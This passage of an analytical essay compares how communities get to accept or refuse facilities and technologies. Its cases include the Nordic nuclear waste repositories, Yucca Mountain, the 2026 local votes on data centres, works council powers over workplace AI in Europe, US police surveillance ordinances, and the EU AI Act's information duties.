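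SKB then concentrated on places with or near existing nuclear plants. By 2009 it was choosing between Oskarshamn and Östhammar. Before it announced the choice, the operators agreed to spend up to 2 billion kronor (then about $250 million) on development in the two municipalities, with three quarters going to the one that lost, since the winner would get the jobs and the investment anyway. The arrangement meant neither council had to hide its doubts to get the money.

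SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. A national fund that the operators pay into paid for the municipality's own experts and, for some years, for environmental groups to scrutinise the plans. In January 2018 an environmental court told the government that SKB had not shown that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB had to produce more evidence, and the council did not vote until October 2020, when it approved the repository by 38 to 7. Construction began in January 2025, and SKB expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s.

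Both repositories are graded "paid for", since the operators would probably not have restored a manor house or funded the losing municipality if they could have built without asking. Storuman and Malå are graded "stopped". Their referendums were only advisory, but the councils could have vetoed a repository later, so SKB had little reason to spend years drilling there.

### Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain

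Under the United States' Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the federal government was to study several sites and the president would recommend one. The host state could then submit a notice of disapproval, which would stand unless both houses of Congress voted to overturn it.

In 1987 Congress ended the comparison of sites and ordered the energy department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It also offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object. Nevada would have had to give up this right, its only formal power over the project, before it knew whether the site was safe. It turned the offer down.

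President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected in April. The House of Representatives overrode the objection by 306 to 117 in May, and the Senate followed in July after a 60–39 vote.

Yet the repository does not exist. In 2004 Nevada persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down the 10,000-year limit on the site's safety standard. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada became majority leader in 2007 and worked to cut the project's funding. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress then stopped paying for the project, on which the government had spent about $15 billion. The fuel remains at dozens of sites, and taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion because the government failed to collect the fuel.

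| Site | Who could refuse | What they decided | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Eurajoki's council, without an override | Yes, 20–7 | Built, with a trial run in 2024 |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Östhammar's council, with an override | Yes, 38–7 | Under construction |
| Yucca Mountain, United States | The state of Nevada, with an override by Congress | No | Abandoned without receiving any waste |

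Yucca Mountain is graded "stopped", but it was stopped by lawsuits and a well-placed senator, not by Nevada's formal objection. A smaller or less lucky state might now have a repository. Unlike the state, officials in Nye County, where the mountain is, have generally wanted the licensing to continue, so the county might have consented if it had held the veto.

### What American towns decided about data centres

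The first of the 2026 votes was in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee. On 7 April, 66 percent of voters (2,710 to 1,371) chose to require voter approval for large tax increment districts. In such a district, the city pays some of a development's costs and recovers the money from the extra property tax it generates. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the rule applies to districts with a projected base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million.

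A factory that wanted a tax district would need the same approval, but a data centre that can do without a tax district would not. The measure also came too late for the campus that prompted much of the anger, which the company Vantage had already planned. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the measure as a restriction on future data centres and the Vantage campus as "unchanged" by the vote.

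Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, went further on 2 June, when about 86 percent of voters backed a permanent ban on data centres, which later councils cannot repeal by themselves. But the developer, HMC StratCap, had already withdrawn in March and said it would not fight the ballot measure, according to the magazine Governing. Public anger was probably the main reason the project stopped, though the prospect of a vote that the company expected to lose may have helped. In the invented town of Alder, the veto had most of its effect through the prospect of a vote.

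On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count, in which 27 measures against data centres passed and 13 that would have helped them failed. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages working with the campaign group Conserve Ohio amended their charters, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

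These totals overstate the number of bans. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, says that outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. But some of the 27 successful measures only express opposition, and defeating a measure that would have helped developers leaves the existing rules in place. A developer's options after a vote depend on the kind of measure.

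| Kind of measure | Example | What a developer can do after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Monterey Park | Ask voters to repeal it |
| Ban above a certain size | Trenton, Ohio: nothing above 25 megawatts (MW) | Build something smaller |
| Ban for a fixed period | Ottawa, Kansas: no hyperscale centres for 10 years | Wait |
| Approval requirement | Port Washington: a vote on each large tax district | Make voters an offer, or do without the district |
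| Vote on a rezoning | Augusta Township, Michigan: whether to uphold a rezoning for one project | Change the plan and apply again |
| Vote to allow data centres | Boulder City, Nevada: whether to allow them in one valley | Propose a different site or new terms |
| Advisory vote | A statement that residents are opposed | Go ahead, if the council still agrees |

An approval requirement is the closest of these to the Swedish and Finnish veto, because the developer can come back with a better offer. Under a ban, the developer has nobody to negotiate with, and residents would need to organise another vote before they could accept any payment. Some residents may prefer a ban for that reason, because a council with the power to negotiate might give in to the developer.

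### Disputes over whether to hold a vote

Several of these contests depended on petition rules. In Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, five residents collected 336 valid signatures for a ban. The charter required signatures from 10 percent of the city's "electors". The residents took this to mean people who had voted in the last general election, and by that reading they needed 128. The council counted everyone registered to vote and demanded 820. *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (WYSU, 2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the residents. In September the same court kept a measure in Wilmington off the ballot (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

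In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a data centre zone submitted 21,029 valid signatures for a referendum, more than the 15,611 they needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, reports that Maryland's top court blocked the vote because zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum. The court also found the question unclear. The county has since negotiated an agreement with the developer.

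Residents of Independence, Missouri, were too late to force a vote on more than $6 billion in tax breaks for an AI data centre. The city argued that the ordinance had already taken effect, and KCUR (2026) reports that a judge ruled against the residents in March. In Mason, Michigan, opponents petitioned for a referendum on the city's data centre ordinance because they thought it too weak. The council avoided a vote by repealing the ordinance, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same one again at its next meeting.

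In Kansas, residents can petition for a new ordinance only if it is "legislative", meaning it makes a general rule. They cannot petition to reverse an "administrative" decision, such as one that applies existing rules to a particular site. El Dorado argued that a proposed ban was administrative, but in August a court ruled that it was legislative. In October a judge let Ottawa's residents vote on their ban too (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Ottawa residents win case against city*), and it passed easily two weeks later.

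Edgerton, also in Kansas, sued two residents over their petition. A judge dismissed the case on 3 September under a state law against lawsuits meant to silence public participation (Gaug, 2026, *Judge dismisses City of Edgerton’s lawsuit against two residents*). Edgerton will hold a special election in the spring on a ten-year data centre ban, according to KSHB's *Edgerton, Kansas voters to decide on 10-year data center ban* (2026).

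### Trenton and vested rights

Trenton's ban passed with about 80 percent of the vote. The property company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data centre there, ten times the new limit, and on 12 November it sued the city in federal court. It argues that the ban is unconstitutional and that the company has a vested right to finish, meaning a legal claim to complete a project that already has its permits even if the rules change.

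| Date | What happened in Trenton |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The city changes its zoning to allow data centres in the industrial district |
| September 2025 | The city starts approving Prologis's plans |
| 16 December 2025 | The city issues a zoning certificate |
| 29 April 2026 | A neighbour appeals against the approval of the site plan |
| June 2026 | The appeal fails |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters ban data centres above 25 MW |
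| 9 November 2026 | Lawyers for residents demand that the city revoke the certificate |
| 12 November 2026 | Prologis sues |
| 19 November 2026 | Residents ask to join the case |

The case for vested rights is partly about fairness. Prologis says it has spent more than $42 million relying on the city's approvals, and few companies would build if a later vote could make a half-finished building illegal. The case against vested rights is that they reward haste. The city kept issuing permits while the neighbour's appeal was pending, and each permit strengthened the company's claim against a vote that residents were only starting to organise.

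An Ohio Supreme Court decision from two weeks before the vote shows where the line may fall. In October 2025, Bristolville 25 Developer sent the village of Lordstown a draft site plan for four data centres. The village banned data centres weeks later, then replaced the ban with a moratorium that now runs to the end of 2026. Bristolville asked the court to make the village apply the rules in force when the company submitted its plan. It relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin*, a 1960 decision in which the court held that an owner's right to a building permit is secure once the owner applies for it.

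Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) reports that the court ruled unanimously for the village. A site plan review is only a step before a permit application, and Bristolville had not finished its review, so it had nothing the moratorium could take away. Prologis passed the review stage almost a year before the vote, so its case is much stronger.

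It is also unclear how hard Trenton will fight. The city says it will defend the lawsuit, but its council tried to keep the ban off the ballot. In their request to join the case, the residents argued that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). If the judge lets them in, they could object to a settlement in which the city agrees not to apply the ban. *Court allows construction company to argue for data center* (The Times Leader, 2026) reports that in August the Ohio Supreme Court let the builder join an earlier case about the site to protect its investment. The residents want similar standing to protect their vote.

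*Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reports that construction was continuing in mid-November, so the project is "unchanged" so far, though the ban may still stop the next project.

New rules can have some influence even on a project that is exempt from them, as in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. The city tightened its zoning in October, but its planning commission approved a data centre under the old rules because the developers had applied before the change. The developers say they will try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible. If they make expensive changes that no permit requires, the case would count as a small redesign.

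### Emporia

The dispute in Emporia, a Kansas town of 25,000, began when city leaders announced a data centre on 2 June 2026. The next day, the city commission voted to annex about 1,000 acres for it. Officials had been working with the developer for eight months under nondisclosure agreements, according to a column carried by News From The States.

Residents then struggled to find out who was behind the project. Jay Vehige, an opponent, paid the city $1,740 for its communications about the data centre and was still waiting for them nearly two months later, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As data center debate heats up this Kansas town* (2026). The applicant was a company formed the previous October, with a local lawyer's office as its address. A man supporters had presented as the developer swore in a bankruptcy case in June that he had no interest in the project. Two days later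 the company wired him $3 million, according to court documents described in the association's *Who bankrolls Emporia’s data center bid is the $3 million question* (2026).

A county judge ordered Emporia to put a ban to voters, and the commission placed it on the November ballot. Harwood was the only place where the industry won that day, so Emporia's ban presumably passed. But the ordinance cannot take effect while litigation continues, according to the trade site Techstrong.it. Whether the vote constrains anyone will depend on what the developer can lawfully do in the meantime. If it obtains permits and starts building, it could soon have the same claim to vested rights as Prologis.

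### Why the answers differed

How well a company treats people partly explains whether they accept nuclear waste or refuse a data centre, but the two sets of votes are less comparable than they look.

Elected councils tended to accept nuclear waste repositories and data centres, while voters tended to reject them. Councils approved the Nordic repositories, but when Swedes voted directly, in Storuman and Malå, they refused. Östhammar planned a referendum for March 2018 and cancelled it after the court raised its doubts about the canisters. Voters decided the American measures, but American councils often welcomed data centres, as in Trenton, Emporia and Independence.

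The American votes also over-represent towns where residents already opposed a project. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, which usually start because people object to a project. The SKB and Posiva cases lean the other way, because both companies ended up in places where many residents already worked at a nuclear plant and spent fuel was already stored nearby. We therefore can't infer much about how a typical American town would vote from the figure of 40 out of 41, or about a Finnish town with no reactor from Eurajoki.

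Compensation probably explains part of the remaining difference. Eurajoki expected decades of property tax, whereas many American towns give up much of that tax to attract the developer. The Federation of American Scientists collected ten agreements between developers and local governments. The best known is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the developers promised $20 million, split between a foundation and a clean energy fund. But the federation warns that any payment has to be weighed against tax breaks. If a town lets a developer off $90 a year for ten years, it needs a payment of $900 to break even. Residents who learn of both the payment and the tax break may reasonably feel that they are paying for their own compensation.

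But money alone does not win consent. Nevada refused its annual payments because accepting them meant giving up its objection. Östhammar got its agreement on development money in 2009 and could still refuse the repository eleven years later.

That power to withdraw may matter more than the money. If a town can still say no at the end, it can safely let a company study its bedrock, and the company has a reason to answer awkward questions in the meantime. Trenton's residents voted almost a year after the zoning certificate, when they could say no only by banning a project already under construction.

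Trust is harder to separate from the other causes. Sweden's process took 28 years from SKB's invitation to the council's vote. Critics received public money, and a court published its doubts. In Emporia, the annexation came one day after the announcement. Yet one local official told the Federation of American Scientists that the national movement against data centres is "largely misinformed or uninformed", and others described a recent shift from specific complaints about noise or pollution to blanket opposition. If that is right, better treatment by one developer might not change many votes. But water utilities and environmental groups complained to the federation that they could not check a centre's actual water and power use against its owner's promises, and without those figures rumours are difficult to correct.

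A fairer comparison would be a vote on a single data centre, held after independent experts had studied it and the developer had made a binding offer. Port Washington's rule could produce something like this if a developer asks for a tax district there.

### Whether a refusal only moves the facility

Critics say that a local veto only moves a harm to a neighbour. This is partly true of nuclear waste, and in Sweden it worked out rather well. The fuel had to go somewhere, and after Malå and Storuman refused it, SKB found a municipality that agreed. The refusals helped direct the repository to people who minded it less. In the United States, by contrast, Nevada's successful opposition left the waste beside reactors whose neighbours never agreed to store it permanently.

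A data centre has many more possible sites than a repository, so a few refusals are unlikely to keep it from being built. Suppose that each town a developer approaches has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has accepted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, after ten towns and 96 percent after thirty. In practice the towns' decisions are not independent, because national mood affects them all, and each refusal delays the developer. Still, nearly every project could find a site even if most towns refused.

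There is little direct evidence of relocation, especially for votes that are only a month old. Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area, which fits the critics' account. Project Blue, a large data centre planned near Tucson, Arizona, fits it less well. In August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site, and the data centre would have relied on the city for water. The developer kept the project on the same site, outside the city limits, but switched to a cooling system that uses far less water, so the outcome counts as "redesigned".

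Where the facilities go matters as much as whether they move. SKB went to a municipality that could have refused. An American developer can go to a county in Maryland, where residents cannot force a referendum on zoning, or to a town too poor to turn down the tax revenue. Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and quotes an organiser in Florida who says companies choose such places deliberately. If refusals in well-organised towns push more projects towards people with less power, local vetoes could worsen the distribution of harm while protecting the towns that hold them.

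A rule covering a larger area would leave developers fewer places to move to. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centre permits, and campaigners in Ohio have proposed adding Trenton's 25 MW limit to the state constitution. Developers could still build in another state. A statewide ban would also apply to towns that want a data centre, including any that would have accepted one on the terms Östhammar obtained.

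## Giving workers or elected councils approval over AI systems

Refusing a data centre gives a town no say over the AI its residents encounter at work or on the street, but works councils and city councils sometimes have one. In much of Europe, employees can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. In some US cities, the police need the city council's approval to acquire surveillance technology.

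### One call centre under three laws

Suppose a company with 400 employees wants to use AI software to score the speed and politeness of every call its staff take. Managers will see the scores, and the works council objects.

| | Netherlands | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer needs | The council's consent | The council's agreement | The council's opinion |
| If the council says no | The employer can ask a judge for permission | Either side can go to a conciliation committee | The employer can go ahead once the consultation ends |
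| Who has the last word | The judge | The committee | The employer |
| If the employer starts early | The council can declare the decision void | The council can ask a labour court to stop it | The council can ask a court to suspend the software |

Article 27 of the Dutch Works Councils Act requires the works council's consent for systems that are meant for monitoring staff or suitable for it. A judge may override a refusal only if it is unreasonable or the employer has weighty business reasons. For other important new technology, Article 25 gives the council only a right to advise. An employer that rejects the advice must wait a month before carrying out its decision, during which the council can go to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam. The court can overturn the decision only if no reasonable employer would have made it.

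The Dutch council's power therefore depends largely on what the software records. If the call centre bought AI that only drafts replies to customers, the council could probably do no more than advise. If the same product also logged how often each employee rewrites its drafts, the council could refuse it.

The German Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (section 87(1) no. 6, English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice). Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the courts have extended this right to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer means to do with it. Software with AI components will regularly qualify, according to CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*.

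If the two sides cannot agree, each appoints the same number of members to a conciliation committee with an independent chair. These members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they resume the discussion and vote again with the chair, who can break the tie. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. The employer pays for the committee. The law also treats an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI.

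The committee can also set terms. It might allow the call scores for training but ban their use in dismissals, or let managers see results for teams but not for individuals. Neither side can be sure of the chair's vote, so both have a reason to settle. Mining companies in Australia are in a stronger position, because the tribunal that decides native title disputes has allowed 97 percent of the projects it ruled on.

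*A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), from the CHRO Association, an American employers' body, warns that German employee representatives hold "a veto, not just a voice". They do, though the conciliation committee can override it. Austria's veto is stronger. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) describes a rule that makes monitoring systems that affect human dignity unlawful without the works council's consent, and no conciliation board can give that consent in the council's place. Employers and councils can still disagree about whether call scoring affects human dignity.

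The German right protects workers from being watched by their employer, so it gives them little help if they worry that ChatGPT will replace them. In January 2024, the labour court refused a Hamburg works council's request to make an employer block ChatGPT, which the company had let staff use through their own accounts in a web browser. The court's reason was that the employer could not see what employees typed and so could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. The council would have had a much better case if the company had bought licences and kept logs.

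### How French councils delay AI they cannot refuse

French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the works council before introducing new technology. The consultation normally lasts one month, or two if the council appoints an expert. If the council gives no opinion by then, its silence counts as a negative opinion, but the employer may still proceed.

The first French ruling on workplace AI came from a court in Nanterre, near Paris. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes the dispute. In January 2024 a company told its works council about several planned AI applications. The council repeatedly asked to be consulted, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. By November the council was back in court because employees were already using the tools.

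The company said it was only testing the AI programs, but according to Ogletree Deakins' *Nanterre Court Of Justice Issues First Decision About Introduction Of AI* (2025), it had trained the whole communications department in one and given another to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer. In February 2025 the Nanterre court held that this was a first stage of implementation. It suspended the project until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

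The council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day if the company disobeyed. The court set it at €1,000 a day per violation for up to ninety days, a maximum of €90,000 each. A large company might pay that to keep a tool it valued, although defying a court has other consequences. The case counts as "delayed".

French judges have since disagreed about when an employer has to consult.

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Ruling |
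|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Suspended until consultation |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a human resources chatbot | No consultation needed |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two AI programs for recording employees' skills, in place of an older one | Consultation needed |
| Paris, February 2026 | A four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot for volunteers | No consultation needed |
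| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an editorial assistant at a media company | Suspended until consultation |

The rulings are easier to reconcile if the test is the effect on employees. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* interprets the January 2026 decision this way. The older skills program already used AI and the new ones added little, but the court required a consultation because the employer was extending them to the whole company and using their data in annual reviews. The Copilot trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided on a full rollout. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* adds that a prolonged trial could still give the council a right to be consulted, since the rollout might otherwise be settled before the council had a say.

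The appeal court's ruling is the most useful for works councils. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court considered a technology can be new to a company even if the rest of the industry already uses it. The court reached the same conclusion even though some journalists had already started using AI on their own initiative.

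The skills software case has the best evidence that a council changed an employer's behaviour. According to the judgment (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026), the works council of CS Group France asked the company in September 2025 to pause the deployment, and was allowed to bring an urgent case in November. The company then suspended both programs until the court ruled. It had treated the deployment as something it only had to inform the council about, so the lawsuit probably caused the pause.

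These courts can stop an employer from using the software during a dispute, which no court did to halt the projects that Greenpeace challenged at Mochovce and the Sámi herders challenged at Fosen. France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation (2024), has confirmed that a judge may suspend a measure until the employer has consulted the council. But none of the rulings in the table requires an employer to change its software after the consultation. A council that wants changes has to get them while the employer is in a hurry to start using the software.

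### What works councils have achieved

The best recent evidence on works councils and AI comes from two surveys of German companies that all have a council, reported in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). Interviewers spoke to managers at 440 companies in 2025 and to works council members at 233 of them. Only 53 percent of the councils said they took part in introducing new technology, and 35 percent in planning it. German law requires employers to consult the council about plans to use AI, so these figures mean that many councils have to fight for consultation they are legally owed.

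Councils and employers are signing more agreements specifically about AI, however. Four companies had one in the 2024 survey and 31 in the 2025 survey. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase is not just the result of surveying different companies. An agreement shows that the two sides negotiated, but it may only describe what the employer planned anyway. Comparing it with the employer's first draft would show whether the council won any concessions.

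Only 17 percent of the councils had used their right to an expert, and 28 percent reported disputes with management over what counts as AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that some of these disputes may be about money, because the employer has to pay for the expert if the software is AI.

The strongest study of the effects on workers is about industrial robots. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed workers at German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and compared them with similar workers elsewhere. Robots made blue-collar workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with a works council. Those plants also trained more of their staff, and their lead over plants without a council grew from about 5 to 15 percentage points around the time the robots arrived, then shrank back.

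Works councils did not stop plants from buying robots. Plants with a council bought better robots and saw faster productivity growth afterwards. One explanation is that an employer who cannot easily dismiss people has no reason to buy a machine that barely outperforms them. But employees decide whether to elect a council, and those who do may already work at better-run plants. The councils' positive effect on job retention also disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, since employers there wanted to keep their staff anyway. These findings about robots may not apply to chatbots, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project calls the role of worker voice in AI adoption "largely unstudied".

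Employers complain that German works councils' right of approval covers too much. The law firm Luther writes that some councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights, and the employers' association Südwesttextil wants the law to cover only significant monitoring (*KI in der Arbeitswelt*, 2025). They have a point about the scope, because the Federal Labour Court has applied the rule even to attendance lists in Excel. Councils can therefore demand unrelated concessions in return for approving trivial software. A threshold based on the effect on employees, like the one emerging in France, would remove the trivial cases, but it would also give employers a new way to argue that a system is exempt.

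A bigger weakness is that many workers have no council. Kohaut and Schnabel (2024), in *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany*, found that almost two thirds of private-sector workers were not covered by worker co-determination. If the call centre's employees had never elected a council, their employer could introduce the scoring software without asking anyone, though data protection and other general laws would still apply.

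### Council votes on police surveillance

In the United States, the closest equivalent for police technology is an ordinance that requires a vote by elected councillors. By 2021, twenty-five jurisdictions had passed some version of one, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). Oakland, California, has one of the strongest. After residents organised against a surveillance centre planned for the port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in 2016.

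1. The police write a policy for using the tool and a report on its likely effects.
2. The commission reviews both and makes a recommendation.
3. The city council considers the recommendation in public. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the policy safeguards civil liberties.
4. If the council approves, the police report on their use of the tool every year.

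The commission only advises, but the law requires the police to consult it. A council that approves a tool has to defend a specific finding. Residents don't vote on the tool themselves, so they depend on councillors who also hear from the police, shopkeepers and victims of crime.

Council vote tallies would not show much about the ordinances' influence, because they leave out the tools that police departments never proposed. City records may not help either. Pandey and Saxena note that Oakland's records count the acquisitions the commission reviewed, which measures the commission's workload.

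Police departments can also avoid the vote. Oakland's commission had no full-time staff to follow up on document requests, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding records the commission had asked for. Detroit's ordinance, passed the same year, has an exception for "exigent circumstances". Tawana Petty, who had campaigned for years against facial recognition in the city, objected that the police would define such circumstances themselves and that the council could approve extensions in closed session.

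New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 so that police could use it to identify suspects in violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live facial recognition alerts about wanted people for two years, which the ordinance did not allow. The police chief had paused the alerts that April. An ordinance that covers only the technology police buy would not apply to alerts from a private network.

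Elected officials or voters can weaken the rules, as officials did in New Orleans in 2022 and voters did in San Francisco with Proposition E. But both had to do it in public, which is harder than ignoring a consultation.

Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017, before the city had its ordinance. Pandey and Saxena say the contract had no public input or council approval. When it came up for renewal in September 2020, Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract anyway and left the deployment unchanged. One member, James Tate, said victims of crime wanted police to have every available tool.

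A lawsuit over a wrongful arrest did more. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match. Under a 2024 settlement, they may not arrest anyone or put anyone in a photo line-up based on a facial recognition result alone. The settlement earns the grade "redesigned", but it came only after Williams had spent about 30 hours in custody.

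### San Francisco's armed robots

A vote can also force the police to put in writing something nobody had noticed. Since 2022, California police have needed their local elected body to approve a policy on military equipment, which includes remote-controlled robots. San Francisco's police had several of these robots, mostly for inspecting bombs. A person controls them, so the case is mainly useful as a test of the approval procedure.

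While the Board of Supervisors was reviewing the draft policy, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence banning the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed allowing robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. They had in mind a robot carrying explosives. On 29 November 2022 the Board approved the police version by 8 votes to 3, after adding that only senior officers could authorise such force.

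The decision made news around the world, and protesters gathered at City Hall. San Francisco requires two votes on an ordinance, and the second is normally a formality. But on 6 December the Board voted 8–3 to ban deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The policy counts as "redesigned" because the police asked for a power and did not get it. Protest changed the supervisors' minds, but the approval rule gave the protesters a proposal to oppose. Without the rule, the police might never have published their intentions. The second vote was just as important, because it gave opponents a week to organise while the supervisors could still change course without repealing anything.

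### Allegheny County, where service providers stood in for families

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in child protection since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report abuse or neglect, the tool scores the family's risk from records the county already holds. A call screener sees the score and helps decide whether to investigate. Poor families use more public services, so the county tends to hold more records about them.

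The county consulted more than most. It commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, and says it held six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as participants, but none of the official documents Pandey and Saxena read lists families under investigation. A service provider may know these families well, but it does not risk losing a child and may depend on the county for funding.

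Some parents objected in principle to treating signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The official documents record neither this objection nor any answer from the county. The ethical review focused on accuracy and cited "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". This is a serious argument, because a less accurate tool would miss more children in danger and lead the county to wrongly investigate more families. But it assumes that the county should score families at all, which the parents disputed.

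Call screeners have limited the tool's influence more than the consultation with families did. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis that found the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. Screeners using their own judgement reduced it to 9 percent. As far as the documents show, the families did not change how the tool was deployed.

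Pandey and Saxena blame a "legibility trap", in which agencies record participation in categories that have no room for a demand not to deploy. This describes Allegheny's documents well, but it is hard to test as a general explanation because they also treat Oakland's better results as the same trap in a different place. A simpler explanation is that Oakland's council had to vote, while Allegheny's families had no vote, so the county could have ignored their objection even if it had recorded it carefully.

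Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's. Families in Oregon had no veto either. Bad publicity can sometimes stop a system that the people affected can't veto, but only if a journalist takes an interest in their problem.

### San Francisco's objections to robotaxis

In 2023 two companies, Cruise and Waymo, wanted to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry paying passengers. The city's government can send both agencies comments, as any member of the public can.

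In their comments, San Francisco's transport agencies asked for a gradual expansion with better data on the cars' failures, and the fire department listed dozens of times robotaxis had got in the way of its crews. The commission postponed its vote twice, then approved both companies by 3 votes to 1 on 10 August. One of the three commissioners in favour was a former Cruise lawyer.

A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. In October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had misrepresented the car's safety. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

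San Francisco's objections rate as "delayed" at most, because the commission postponed its vote for weeks. Cruise was "stopped", but by a state regulator after an accident. The gradual expansion the city asked for might have kept the car in that accident off the street, though nobody can know.

Waymo's record is the best argument against giving San Francisco a veto. The company kept its permits and expanded, and according to its published data, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the city had refused both Waymo and Cruise in 2023, it would have avoided Cruise's accident but might also have lost a service that makes its streets safer. The power to limit the number of cars until the companies produced better data would have addressed the city's complaint better than a veto.

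A 2024 bill that would have let California cities regulate robotaxis failed, so the state kept control of permits. A separate 2024 law lets police, from July 2026, issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must report the notice to the DMV, which decides how to respond.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives people affected by an AI system several rights to information but no veto. Most of these rights apply to uses the act classes as high-risk, such as scoring employees' performance, deciding on welfare benefits and assessing creditworthiness.

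| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | Employers | Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work |
| Article 26(11) | Deployers whose system makes or assists decisions about people | Tell those people that they are subject to it |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and notify a regulator |
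| Article 86 | Deployers whose system contributed to a decision with serious effects | Explain the system's role to the person, if asked |

The act would require the call centre to tell its staff about the scoring software, but not to wait for their opinion. Any duty to wait has to come from national law, which the act leaves in place. Recital 92, which Ogletree Deakins quotes, calls the right to information "ancillary and necessary" to protecting fundamental rights. This right adds little for a German works council, but it may be the only warning that employees without a council get.

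Article 27 is the closest the act comes to consultation. A welfare agency would have to describe who its fraud-detection system could harm, how staff would oversee it and how people could complain. The act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the groups likely to be affected, where appropriate, but the article doesn't require it. An agency could therefore ask service providers to speak for claimants, as Allegheny County did.

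According to Mayer Brown (2026), the act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and its bans on certain uses have been in force since February 2025. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare. Anyone relying on these duties should check the current text of Article 113, which sets the dates. Works councils can already use their rights under national law.

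## Drafting a veto over an AI deployment

The EU AI Act doesn't let people refuse an AI system, so a city that wants to give them a veto has to write its own rules. Poor drafting can leave people with a veto they have no realistic chance of using.

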